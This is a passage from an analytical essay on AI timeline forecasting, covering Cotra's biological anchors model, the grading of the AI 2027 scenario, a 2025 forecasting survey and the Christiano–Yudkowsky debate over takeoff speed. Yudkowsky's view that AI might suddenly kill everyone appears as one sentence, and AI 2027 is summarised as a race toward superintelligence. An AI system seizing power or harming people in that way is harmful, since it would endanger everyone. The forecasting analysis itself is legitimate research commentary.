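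The third quantity is the effective horizon length, roughly the amount of data, measured in seconds, needed to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse. It may be one second for predicting the next word, but could be millions of seconds for a skill whose results show only after months. Cotra allowed values from one second to 10^9 seconds, about 32 years, and called the horizon length her largest source of uncertainty.

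The other anchors are cruder. For the evolution anchor, Cotra assumed that about 10^21 creatures were alive at any time, each computing as much as a nematode worm. The genome anchor gives the model as many parameters as the human genome has bytes. She gave the lifetime anchor little weight, partly because it implied a substantial chance that a model trained with as much compute as AlphaStar, an existing program that plays the video game StarCraft, would already be transformative.

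Cotra spread each anchor over many orders of magnitude, so the running total of probability rises smoothly as compute increases. If each anchor were a single number, the total would pass 50 per cent at 3 × 10^34 operations. For any year, the probability that transformative AI is affordable is the share of the combined distribution that lies below the amount of compute developers can buy that year.

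### How a requirement becomes a year

Better algorithms let developers reach the same performance with less compute. Forecasters therefore multiply physical compute by the gain in efficiency and call the result effective compute. If the requirement is R times the effective compute developers can afford today, and that amount grows by a factor of g each year, the wait is log R / log g years.

Suppose that a transformative model needs 1,000 times the effective compute affordable at the start of 2027.

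| Physical compute, growth per year | Algorithms, gain per year | Effective compute, growth per year | Years to 1,000 times | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 3 times | 12 times | 2.8 | Late 2029 |
| 4 times | 1.4 times | 5.6 times | 4.0 | Start of 2031 |
| 1.5 times | 1.4 times | 2.1 times | 9.3 | Spring 2036 |

The conditional claim that 1,000 times today's effective compute would be enough thus gives three dates spread over more than six years. Someone who predicted 2036 and saw the model arrive in 2029 could have been exactly right about the compute requirement.

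A mistake about the compute requirement can also be harder to notice when compute grows quickly, because it changes the date less. If the true requirement were 10,000 times today's compute, the wait would be 3.1 years longer at the slowest growth rate but only 0.9 years longer at the fastest.

Cotra assumed that algorithmic progress would halve the compute needed every two to three years, and that the price of computing would halve every 2.5 years until it had fallen a millionfold. Spending on the largest training run would rise rapidly to 2025, then double every two years until it reached one per cent of the GDP of the largest economy. If algorithmic progress halves the compute needed every 2.5 years, the effective compute of the largest training run grows by a factor of 1.32 × 1.32 × 1.41, or about 2.5, each year after 2025.

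According to Epoch AI's summary, the model gave transformative AI a probability of about 8 per cent before 2030, 47 per cent before 2050 and 78 per cent before 2100. The median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision.

By 2022 Cotra had moved her median to about 2040. Epoch AI's comparison of forecasts lists her revised probabilities as 15 per cent before 2030 and 60 per cent before 2050. Part of this change was unrelated to the path. She had come to think that a model able to automate most AI research would be enough, because it could speed up everything else. This set a lower threshold for the outcome and so reduced the compute required.

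### Which inputs were wrong

The blogger Scott Alexander reviewed the forecast in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). He drew on John Crox's 2025 assessment of a successor model that Tom Davidson published in 2023. Davidson added the possibility that AI speeds up its own development, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043.

By Alexander's account, Cotra's and Davidson's inputs implied that effective compute would grow by a factor of 3.6 a year. It actually grew by a factor of 10.7 a year. Over five years, that error compounds to a factor of more than 200.

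The two forecasters predicted spending and the price of computing well, so they more or less predicted the boom in data centres. They did not account for training runs getting longer, which added to physical compute. Their main error was in algorithms, which improved by a factor of about 3 a year instead of the 1.3 they had assumed. Algorithms account for a factor of 2.3 in the yearly gap between forecast and outcome, and physical compute accounts for the remaining factor of 1.3.

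Cotra had acknowledged this weakness, writing that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any of her model's other three main components. Her main source was a 2020 paper by Hernandez and Brown, who measured how much compute it took to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. By 2019 it took 44 times less, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. Cotra lengthened the halving time to two to three years, reasoning that researchers can aim directly at a narrow benchmark but nobody can yet aim directly at a transformative model.

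Hernandez and Brown's own rate, about 1.7 times a year, would still have been far too slow. The lengthening accounts for a little under a third of the error, and the choice of evidence accounts for the rest. Matching AlexNet was an easy task by 2019, and Alexander explains that measured progress can differ tenfold between hard tasks and easy ones, where researchers have already found the obvious improvements.

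Epoch AI's data support the corrected inputs. Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 operations in 2020. The first model that Epoch AI estimates at over 10^26 was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025. Training compute therefore grew at least 3.4 times a year, close to the 3.6 in Alexander's review for physical compute alone. Epoch AI also estimates that new training techniques and better data cut the compute needed to develop a given model by a factor of three each year. The two rates multiply to about 10 times a year. This agreement isn't independent evidence, because Crox took his figures from Epoch AI.

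### What the date would have been

Alexander reports that Davidson's model, run with the corrected inputs, gives 2030. A rough calculation for Cotra's model gives a similar date. It starts from GPT-3's compute in 2020, takes 3 × 10^34 operations as the requirement, which is 10^11 times as much, and ignores her limits on spending and prices.

| Growth in effective compute | Times per year | Year reached |
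|---|---|---|
| Cotra's assumptions for the years after 2025 | 2.5 | 2048 |
| The same, with algorithms improving 3 times a year | 5.6 | 2035 |
| The growth that Alexander reports | 10.7 | 2031 |

Correcting algorithmic progress alone removes 13 of the 17 years between the first date and the last.

Crox made two changes to Davidson's model. The faster growth alone moved full automation of the economy from 2040 to late 2034, and the rest of the shift to 2030 came from cutting the requirement from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 effective operations. He cut it because he judged that the models of late 2024 could already automate about 2.5 per cent of AI research tasks, though he admitted that this figure was hard to support with data. The recalculation therefore doesn't show that the original requirement was right and only the growth path was wrong.

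The 2030 date is not an observed result either. Alexander calls Cotra's date wrong because informed opinion now expects AI to match people in all areas between the late 2020s and the 2040s, so he is comparing her forecast with other forecasts. Several of Cotra's inputs have proved wrong, but her forecast of a 50 per cent chance by 2050 is still unresolved, and she gave about an 8 per cent chance to the years before 2030.

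Whether 8 per cent was too low is still a fair question. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, argued in 2022 that the model was overconfident because it used single values for price trends and algorithmic progress instead of ranges. A range for algorithmic progress that extended to a threefold improvement per year would have put much more probability on early dates, and readers would have seen which input mattered most. The pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist had also pointed out in passing that Cotra's forecast of algorithmic progress rested on one paper about image classifiers, but his main complaint was that the model merely assumed Moore's law would continue.

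### Yudkowsky's objection to the requirement

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that correcting the inputs could not fix the method. He said the date depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power a given level of knowledge requires. Forecasters can extrapolate the first, but they have no good measure of the second and know almost nothing about the third, for which biology gives a single data point from a process quite unlike AI research.

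Yudkowsky illustrated this with energy. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody concludes that AI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. Brains and chips use energy too differently for the comparison to help. He argued that they use computation just as differently, and that comparing their computation seems more useful only because people know less about it.

Cotra's model does account for growing knowledge, through its rate of algorithmic progress. Yudkowsky replied that new ideas don't just steadily reduce the compute that old methods need. By his calculation, if the compute required halved every two to three years, the methods of 2006 could match any AI system of 2021 given around fifty times as much compute, which he found absurd. At the corrected rate of 3 times a year, the factor over those fifteen years is about 14 million. This avoids the absurdly small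 number but leaves open whether the older methods would have worked with any amount of compute.

He also cited a half-joking law, which he credits to Charles Platt, that forecasts always put human-level AI thirty years away. The 2020 report's median of 2050 fits this law. That is a reason to carefully check the inputs that left room for judgement, such as the slow rate of algorithmic progress Cotra assumed, though it doesn't show a mistake in the reasoning.

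One reply is that the estimate works best as a soft upper limit. Training one enormous model with 2020 methods is a brute-force approach, so if it would work at all, researchers will probably find a method that needs less compute by the time they can afford it. For this reason, Cotra thought her model understated the long-run chance of transformative AI. An upper limit can be informative even if nobody builds AI that way, but it still depends on the brute-force approach working, which Yudkowsky doubted as well. He suspected that the exact GPT design, scaled up to the size of a brain, would level off not far beyond GPT-3.

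Alexander replies that events have supported Cotra's method. He had left the dispute open in *Biological Anchors: A Trick That Might Or Might Not Work* (2022). Four years later he judged that AI had improved measurably, mainly through more compute, without the break that Yudkowsky expected. Models that reason at length before answering arrived in 2024, and he counts them as a kink in the trend but not a new paradigm.

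That judgement is hard to test. Effective compute measures how much extra compute an older method would need to match a newer one, so forecasters can record almost any new idea as algorithmic progress. They could say that no break has occurred only if they had agreed beforehand on what would count as one.

Alexander sides with Yudkowsky on the date. Yudkowsky had argued that AI would come before 2050, either because deep learning would produce it quickly or because researchers would find something better first. The dispute was still going in December 2025, when Yudkowsky (2025), in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, asked readers to challenge his view that Open Philanthropy had reached bad timelines through invalid reasoning and let those timelines guide its funding.

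### Whether anyone has tested the requirement

Data from 2020 to 2025 test the path much better than they test the requirement. If algorithms have improved threefold each year since 2020, a run of 10^26 operations in early 2025 was equivalent to nearly 2 × 10^28 operations with 2020 methods, which is already above the lifetime anchor's median. At 10.7 times a year, the largest runs would reach about 10^30 by the end of 2026. No change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution has followed so far, which counts against the lowest part of Cotra's spread. But she gave the lifetime anchor only 5 per cent, and the short-horizon anchor's 10^32 is still about two years away at this pace.

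Cotra's horizon is the length of the examples a model needs to learn from. The evaluator METR instead measures the length of the tasks a model can do, and finds that models already complete tasks that take people hours. Alexander thinks this rules out a horizon of seconds, but language models have learned mostly by predicting the next token and can still do work that takes hours. If anything, this suggests that short training horizons are enough for more kinds of work than Cotra feared. Reinforcement learning makes this less certain, since a model may get its feedback only at the end of a long attempt.

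Alexander also found that removing every anchor except a human brain with a horizon of hours to days hardly changes the model's dates, because the highest and lowest anchors cancel out. This makes the date more robust but a poor test of the requirement. The medium- and long-horizon anchors differ by a factor of about 300. That gap takes 6.4 years to close at Cotra's later growth rate and 2.4 years at growth of 10.7 times a year, so even an exact arrival date would hardly distinguish the two anchors.

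The compute requirement may not be specific to 2020, according to a reader's point that Alexander passed on in *Open Thread 422*. Cotra had estimated that machine learning in 2020 was about 300 times less efficient than the brain, give or take a factor of ten, drawing on comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. The reader, David Schneider-Joseph, pointed out that most of these comparisons had little to do with the algorithms of 2020 and would have given nearly the same answer twenty years earlier or later.

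This matters because the model starts counting algorithmic progress in 2020. Moving that starting point by twenty years changes the requirement by a factor of about 190 if algorithms improve by a factor of 1.3 a year, and by a factor of about 3.5 billion at the corrected rate of 3 a year. The correction therefore makes the requirement much less certain, even though it brings the date closer to current opinion.

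The date-free forecast is that about 3 × 10^34 operations *with 2020 algorithms* would have an even chance of being enough to train transformative AI. Nobody is likely to test this directly, because a developer who could afford such a run would use better algorithms. If transformative AI arrives with far less compute, that won't refute the forecast, because the older methods might still have worked at the larger scale. Forecasters can only convert later runs into their 2020 equivalents using estimates of algorithmic progress, the quantity Cotra got most wrong.

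## AI 2027: grading a dated scenario by its pace

It may be decades before the biological anchors model can be tested, but a scenario that gives figures for every few months can be tested much sooner. The best-known one about AI is *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), who tried to make it as concrete and quantitative as possible so that people could check it. Their organisation, the AI Futures Project, has since graded it several times.

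The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that builds AI to speed up its own AI research. In 2025 its agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, are impressive but unreliable. Coding automation begins in early 2026, and by mid-2026 the Chinese government is merging the country's AI projects to catch up. During 2027 OpenBrain goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. The scenario then splits into two endings, one where the company slows down and one where the race continues.

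The team considered 2027 the most likely single year, but their medians were later. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, co-author Scott Alexander suggested reading AI 2027 as an "80th percentile fast scenario" and reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, had already moved his median for the intelligence explosion to 2028.

### How the pace multiplier works

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) describes how the team learns from a scenario in four steps. Forecasters write down a detailed path, wait, and then check whether events are roughly following it or have gone in a different direction entirely. If events are following the path, the forecasters estimate how fast, and speed up or slow down the rest of the forecast to match.

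That speed is the pace multiplier, the speed of real progress divided by the speed the scenario predicted. For a single measure it comes down to a ratio of waiting times:

pace = time the scenario takes to reach a level / time reality takes to reach it

OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out at the start of April 2025. In the scenario, the leading company is worth $500 billion by June, two to three months later. OpenAI reached that value in October, after about six months, so it moved at between 0.33 and 0.5 times the scenario's pace, depending on the exact dates. Eli Lifland, another co-author, gives the team's grade as 0.44 in a comment on the blog Second Thoughts.

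To rescale a later event, the team divides its distance from the starting date by the pace:

new date = start + (scenario date − start) / pace

The team counts from 2025.25 and puts full coding automation at the beginning of 2027, 1.75 years later. At a pace of 0.65, the wait becomes 1.75 / 0.65 = 2.7 years, which moves coding automation to late 2027. The same adjustment moves superintelligence from the end of 2027 to mid-2029. The team then delayed both dates further, to mid-2028 and mid-2030, because it expected training compute and the research workforce to grow more slowly.

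### The February 2026 grades

In February 2026 the team judged that progress on the scenario's quantitative measures was about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. Averages over categories of prediction ranged from 58 to 66 per cent. Averages over single predictions were higher, with a mean of 75 per cent and a median of 84 per cent.

The two averages differ because seven of the fifteen predictions were about compute, which grew mostly on pace. If those seven all had a pace of 1 and the remaining eight, two in each of four other categories, had a pace of 0.55, the mean over predictions would be 0.76 but the mean over the five categories would be 0.64. The team's own averages give quite different dates when applied to the scenario.

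| Average | Pace | Coding fully automated | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest category average | 0.58 | April 2028 | End of 2029 |
| Overall grade | 0.65 | December 2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Mean over predictions | 0.75 | August 2027 | Late 2028 |
| Median over predictions | 0.84 | May 2027 | Mid-2028 |

The team prefers categories because it is more uncertain about what a given amount of compute will achieve than about how much compute there will be. This is a good reason, and the choice lowers the team's own grade. But the team explained its reason in the same post as the results, and a less scrupulous forecaster could use the same freedom to pick a more favorable number.

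Averaging speeds also understates delays. If one measure runs on pace and another at half pace, the average pace is 0.75, which implies waits a third longer than predicted. The actual waits are 1 and 2 times the predicted ones, so they average 50% longer. If the next step in the scenario needs both, it has to wait for the slower one.

A grade of 0.65 is better than it sounds because it is close to the pace Kokotajlo expected at the time. If the scenario's intelligence explosion comes in mid-2027 and his median was mid-2028, he expected progress at about 2.25 / 3.25, or 0.69, of the scenario's pace.

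The team also found most of the qualitative predictions on pace, though some were easy. It admits that a long passage on how companies train their models was already true when published. One clear miss was the size of OpenBrain's lead, which the scenario put at three to nine months, while the team estimated the real lead among American companies at zero to two months.

### Measures that disagree

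SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from real software projects. In AI 2027, the best score rises from 72 per cent to 85 per cent by mid-2025. The best actual score was 74.5 per cent, from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, so models gained only 2.5 of the predicted 13 percentage points.

OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the $18 billion that the scenario predicted, but its valuation lagged. Lifland says that the two together averaged 80 per cent, so revenue must have had a pace of about 1.16. A few months later he judged that valuations were about on trend, close to the scenario's $1 trillion for April 2026. A private company's valuation changes mainly when it raises money, so a grade taken between funding rounds can be very inaccurate.

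The team gave its lowest grade, 17 per cent, to the scenario's estimate of how much AI speeds up research on AI software. Taken literally, that pace would put coding automation in 2035. But Kokotajlo and Lifland explain on Second Thoughts that they had since lowered their estimate of the speed-up at the scenario's start in April 2025, and that they graded progress against the original, higher figure.

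In an invented example, the scenario has AI speeding up research by 13 per cent in April and 25 per cent in December, a gain of 12 points. If the true figures are 3 and 15 per cent, the gain is also 12 points, but each level arrives nearly seven months late. Measured from the scenario's April figure of 13 per cent, however, the true gain is only 2 points, a pace of 0.17. The multiplier can't represent a fixed delay because it stretches the whole path, delaying an event twice as far away by twice as much.

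### The coding time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a time horizon as the length of task, measured by the time a human expert needs, that an AI agent is expected to complete with a given reliability. An agent with an 80 per cent horizon of 25 minutes should succeed four times out of five on tasks that take an expert 25 minutes.

That was GPT-5's figure in August 2025. When tdo (2025) posted it in *tdko's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, another reader pointed out that a curve on AI 2027's graph showed four hours by the end of the year. The team later found an error in the graph. In February 2026, the 80 per cent horizon had a pace of 0.66 against the curve on that graph, and 1.04 against a central curve, from the model behind the scenario, that reaches a superhuman coder in March 2027.

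The rescaling formula gives a date of late November 2027 for coding automation at a pace of 0.66, and early December 2026 at a pace of 1.04. The higher grade fairly tests the team's assumptions, but readers in 2025 could only judge the team by the graph they saw. Forecasters can avoid this problem by publishing their numbers in a table, along with the code that produced them.

To stay on the central curve, time horizons would have to grow much faster than METR's original trend. The curve reaches an 80 per cent horizon of about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. That is 288 times GPT-5's 25 minutes of sixteen months earlier, so horizons would have to double about every two months. Doubling every four months, as in METR's original plot, would bring them to less than seven hours. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving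 rapidly*, updated the plot in November with far longer tasks and found that some abilities are still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The comparison with the curve is rough because METR has changed its tasks and the scenario is about a company's best internal model.

The doubling time is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way.

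A tenfold increase in task length is also harder for AI at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that difficulty hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. GPT-5's 80 per cent horizon was still in that easy range, so the pace measured in 2025 may not predict later progress well.

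Horizons are also weak evidence about work that nobody can check automatically. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff found none of the designs useful. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the scenario with data that OpenAI and Google have released on their internal AI use. At 80 per cent success, the scenario's horizons were 111 times as long as those from OpenAI's data and 114 times as long as those from Google's. If Naam is right, the scenario could be nearly on pace on METR's tasks and still far ahead of reality in the work that matters for its story.

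Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, raises the more general problem that AI capability, unlike temperature, has no scale with equal units. The pace multiplier partly avoids this problem because it compares the dates on which the scenario and reality reach the same level, so people need to agree only on which level that is. The problem returns when reality hasn't reached the level yet, as with SWE-bench Verified, because someone then has to decide whether 2.5 points out of 13 is really a fifth of the way.

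### The August and November updates

The team's forecasts changed considerably while it was grading, getting later during 2025. Kokotajlo then moved his median for the Automated Coder earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The team defines an Automated Coder as AI so good that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

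In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put the pace at 70 to 90 per cent and used 75 per cent for rescaling, which gives mid-2027 for the Automated Coder. The rise from 65 per cent doesn't simply mean that progress had sped up, because the team had also dropped old predictions from the calculation, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores (and with them the SWE-bench miss) and the late-2025 compute figures.

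Kokotajlo gave the grade little weight, moving his forecast only one month earlier because of it. He relied mainly on a model that uses coding speed-ups, time horizons and revenue to estimate when the Automated Coder will arrive. A simple version of the coding method starts from his estimate that AI makes engineers twice as fast. The gain, which is the speed multiple minus one, is therefore 1. He expected it to double every five months and to reach 19 when the Automated Coder arrives, making engineers 20 times as fast as they are without AI. That takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the arrival in spring 2028.

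The AI Futures Project also clarified in August that its forecasts assume AI develops as fast as technically feasible. This made them conditional forecasts with dates, so a deliberate slowdown would void them.

In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) prompted a return to 2027 as the expected date. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times) and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred that AI alone was speeding up progress 1.7 times, which would be five months ahead of the scenario. Even Kokotajlo's version of the August model, the team's most aggressive, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4 per cent.

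All the update's authors now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. A company with such a system would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. The forecasters also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

The August and November results are hard to reconcile. At a pace of 0.75, reality in mid-August 2026 had reached April 2026 in the scenario. The November result put reality five months ahead of the scenario, at April 2027. Together they imply that the world went through a year of the scenario in three months, which nobody believes. The August grade averages many measures, whereas the November figure comes from one measure at one company, AI's effect on the speed of AI research. In August that measure had been well behind most of the others.

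Outsiders can't check much of the evidence because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. METR's own researchers were unsure how to interpret it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz readily believed the speed-up, but his *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) still puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent.

### The 2025 forecasting survey

A survey by the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, is an example of grading without rescaling. It asked 421 people, mostly recruited through its newsletter and posts on X, to forecast results for the end of 2025. Epoch AI published the results with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. The last column of the table below divides the actual rise by the forecast rise. Where the survey gives starting scores that include OpenAI's o3 model, the table uses those.

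| Question | Start | Median forecast | Result | Actual rise / forecast rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning problems) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.06 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.56 |
| Cybench (hacking competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.74 |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.35 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.04 |
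| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn | 2.27 |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the top national problem | 0.38% | 2% | 0.625% | 0.15 |

The seven ratios average 1.17, but they vary too much for that average to show that AI was progressing 17 per cent faster than forecast. Forecasters were almost exactly right on two benchmarks, far too low on revenue and far too high on public concern. The revenue ratio also illustrates Lewis's problem with scales, since measuring growth in doublings instead of dollars reduces it from 2.27 to about 1.5. The survey forecasts, like those in AI 2027, were too high on SWE-bench Verified and too low on revenue, although the survey's revenue error was much larger.

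Forecasters could also give ranges that they thought had an 80 per cent chance of containing the result. These ranges contained the true SWE-bench score 87 per cent of the time but the true revenue only 58 per cent of the time, so they were overconfident about revenue. Nobody can test AI 2027 for such overconfidence, because it follows a single path with no ranges around its figures.

The median forecasts that OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings were 60 per cent for cybersecurity, 30 per cent for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and 65 per cent for model autonomy. All three ratings rose. The average Brier score is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from forecasting 50 per cent each time, but three questions are too few to show much. A fourth question, on persuasion, was not scored because OpenAI removed the category.

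People who expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030 were slightly less accurate in forecasting the research benchmarks than people who expected it later, but the difference was not statistically significant. A year of accurate benchmark forecasts is therefore weak evidence that someone is right about when machines will reach that level.

### What would refute the sequence

Rescaling is useful because a forecaster can be right about the order and causes of events but wrong about their speed. If coding automation comes in 2029 and superintelligence follows as described, a reader who rejected the scenario at the end of 2027 would have made a serious mistake. But without a limit, any delay can be treated as a lower pace. At a pace of 0.2, coding automation moves to 2034 and the scenario still counts as "on track". The method requires forecasters to check whether events have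 gone in a different direction, but doesn't specify how to distinguish a wrong path from a slow one.

In August the team described the scenario's mid-2026 section as more of a miss, because the Chinese government had apparently not merged the country's AI projects. But at the team's own pace of 0.75, an event set in mid-2026 isn't due until December. If the merger still hasn't happened by the end of 2027, its pace will be below 0.46, and the team will have to decide whether to call the prediction late or wrong.

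Early grades also mostly test the parts of the story that the team's critics accept. Second Thoughts argues that the view behind AI 2027 and a more cautious one don't diverge much until AI is very advanced. A commenter there says more bluntly that AI 2027 is two stories, ordinary progress until early 2027 and then an enormous jump, and that getting the first right doesn't imply the second is right. Lifland replies that there will be evidence before then, but that people may fail to change their minds because none of it will be obvious.

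The central claim becomes testable if time is measured from the automation of coding instead of from April 2025. In the scenario, superintelligence follows about a year after coding is automated. At 0.65 times the scenario's pace, the gap would be about eighteen months, and the team's adjusted dates from February allow two years. Coding can be counted as automated once a leading company would rather lose all its engineers than its coding AI. If nobody deliberately slows development and AI still can't match top experts at most tasks four years after that, the central claim would be wrong, whether coding was automated in 2027 or 2037.

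A failure of the mechanism would show up sooner. The scenario needs automated coding to speed up AI research as a whole. It would count against the scenario if companies automated their coding and overall progress stayed at its old rate for two years, perhaps because experiments still needed scarce compute or human judgement. METR's findings at Anthropic are evidence against that outcome. The scenario's order of events could also prove wrong if AI took over most other office work while people still did most AI research.

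If events are following the scenario at a slower speed, the multipliers should move closer together as more results come in. In February they ranged from 0.17 to about 1.16. Part of that spread came from the revised starting value and the timing of valuations. But if compute, revenue and test scores keep pace with the scenario for several more years while AI's contribution to research stalls, no single multiplier will make the scenario's sequence match events.

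## Slow or fast takeoff: forecasting the order of economic doublings

AI 2027 puts many events in order, but an order forecast needs only two. The best-known order forecast about AI says that the world economy will double over four years before it first doubles within a single year. It concerns the takeoff, the period in which AI goes from having little influence on the world to having overwhelming influence.

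### Gradual and abrupt change

In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that a gradual takeoff is more likely. A slightly worse version of a technology is easier to build than the best version, so someone will build it first. If AI a little short of "incredibly intelligent" can already transform the economy, growth will have to pass through 30 per cent a year to get from 3 per cent to 3,000.

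Christiano calls this a slow takeoff, but he thinks AI will have large effects well before superintelligence, so people living through those years would see more change, sooner, than in a fast takeoff. His scenario is closer to what the philosopher Nick Bostrom had called a "moderate" takeoff, which lasts months or years, than to Bostrom's "slow" takeoff, which lasts decades or centuries.

Eliezer Yudkowsky expects a much more abrupt takeoff. In a long written exchange that went through the 2018 argument almost line by line (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021), he said he mainly expected the economy to keep growing at about 5 per cent a year until AI suddenly killed everyone. He agreed that slightly weaker systems would come first but denied that they must have only slightly weaker effects. One of his examples was a nuclear pile, where a chain reaction dies out if each neutron leads to 0.999 new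 ones and grows without limit if it leads to 1.001. Another was chimpanzees, which share most of the human brain's design but have far less than a tenth of the human impact. He also thought that regulation would keep weaker AI out of the economy, since it already takes far longer to get permission to sell a vaccine than to design one.

Christiano's answer on chimpanzees is that evolution was not selecting for the ability to build power stations, whereas AI developers try to make their systems useful at every stage. He also argues that if an AI that could take over the world is worth training at some price, then six months earlier it was almost certainly worth investing half as much in one that could transform the economy. Yudkowsky replies that Christiano is assuming there are no thresholds, which is the point in dispute.

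### The doubling test

Christiano calls takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. He adds that an eight-year doubling should also come before a two-year one.

An economy that doubles in n years grows by 2^(1/n) − 1 a year on average. That is 9 per cent for an eight-year doubling, 19 per cent for four years, 41 per cent for two and 100 per cent for one. In a 2021 conversation with Yudkowsky, Christiano put actual growth at 3 to 4 per cent, which doubles output in about twenty years. Even a slow takeoff would therefore be far outside modern experience.

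These two invented paths both end with a one-year doubling.

| Year | Gradual path: growth | Output at year end | Abrupt path: growth | Output at year end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 100 | – | 100 |
| 1 | 10% | 110 | 4% | 104 |
| 2 | 15% | 127 | 4% | 108 |
| 3 | 25% | 158 | 4% | 112 |
| 4 | 35% | 213 | 4% | 117 |
| 5 | 100% | 427 | 100% | 234 |

On the gradual path, output more than doubles in the first four years, so the takeoff is slow. On the abrupt path, output grows by only 17 per cent in those years and then doubles in a single year, so the takeoff is fast.

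This verdict on the abrupt path assumes that the four-year doubling must finish before the fast year starts. If it only has to finish before the fast year ends, the abrupt path counts as slow. With steady growth through year 5, output reaches 208 ten months into that year, up from 103 four years earlier. The four-year doubling is therefore complete two months before the one-year doubling.

If a slow takeoff only requires a four-year doubling of the economy to finish before a one-year doubling finishes, almost any path qualifies. The four years that end with the fast year include all of its growth, so the four-year doubling finishes first if the economy grew at all in the previous three years. Only the stricter reading, in which the four-year doubling must finish before the one-year doubling starts, rules anything out, and Christiano uses it in his own calculations. But Metaculus, a public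 forecasting site, asks in *Will a 8-year gross world product doubling complete before a 2-year doubling* (2022) which doubling will *complete* first. Read literally, the answer is nearly certain to be yes if a two-year doubling ever happens, yet forecasters gave it 61 per cent. They may have had the stricter reading in mind, or doubted that either doubling would come by the end of 2049, when the question is scheduled to resolve. The wording also matters because, in annual statistics, both doublings can first appear in the same year's figure.

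### Historical precedents

In *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020), AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, looked for past takeoffs that would count as fast. It took estimates of world output from Wikipedia, most of them compiled by the economist J. Bradford DeLong. For each date, it worked out how long output had taken to double and whether any doubling that took up to four times as long had finished before that one began.

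It found two cases. Output doubled in the thousand years from 4000 to 3000 BC, but had never before doubled within four thousand years. Output also doubled in the six thousand years from 10,000 to 4000 BC, apparently without ever having doubled within 24,000 years before that. The second case is less certain because the records are sparse. In the 15,000 years just before it, output grew by a third of what a doubling needed, a rate at which doubling would take about 45,000 years.

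Both cases follow the beginnings of agriculture. The Industrial Revolution is not one of them, because each doubling was not much faster than the one before. Christiano had meant his threshold to be more abrupt than anything in history. He conceded that he had got this wrong, though he suspects that better data will make the ancient jumps look less abrupt. He has some reason to suspect this, because the early figures are mostly guesses about population multiplied by a nearly constant output per person. A fast takeoff may have a precedent, but the figures are too rough to estimate how often to expect one.

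### Why Christiano's probability rose

*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander's summary of the dispute, puts Christiano's probability of a fast takeoff at about a third. In a later reply to *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, Christiano wrote that his estimate had risen from 30 per cent to between 40 and 50 per cent.

The post he was answering divides the economy into a part driven by AI and everything else. If the AI part starts tiny and multiplies every year, it hardly affects the total until it is nearly as large as the rest, and then it dominates almost immediately. So AI could improve steadily for decades and still produce a fast takeoff in the output figures.

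Christiano responded with a simple model in which AI is a perfect substitute for people, so total output is human output plus AI output. The table below gives the model's results for several growth rates, assuming human output grows by 3 per cent a year. The second column shows the ratio of AI output to human output when the first one-year doubling begins.

| Yearly growth of AI output | AI output as a share of human output | Growth of world output over the previous four years | Takeoff |
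|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 194% | 3.1 times | Slow |
| 3 times | 97% | 2.2 times | Slow |
| 4 times | 49% | 1.7 times | Fast |
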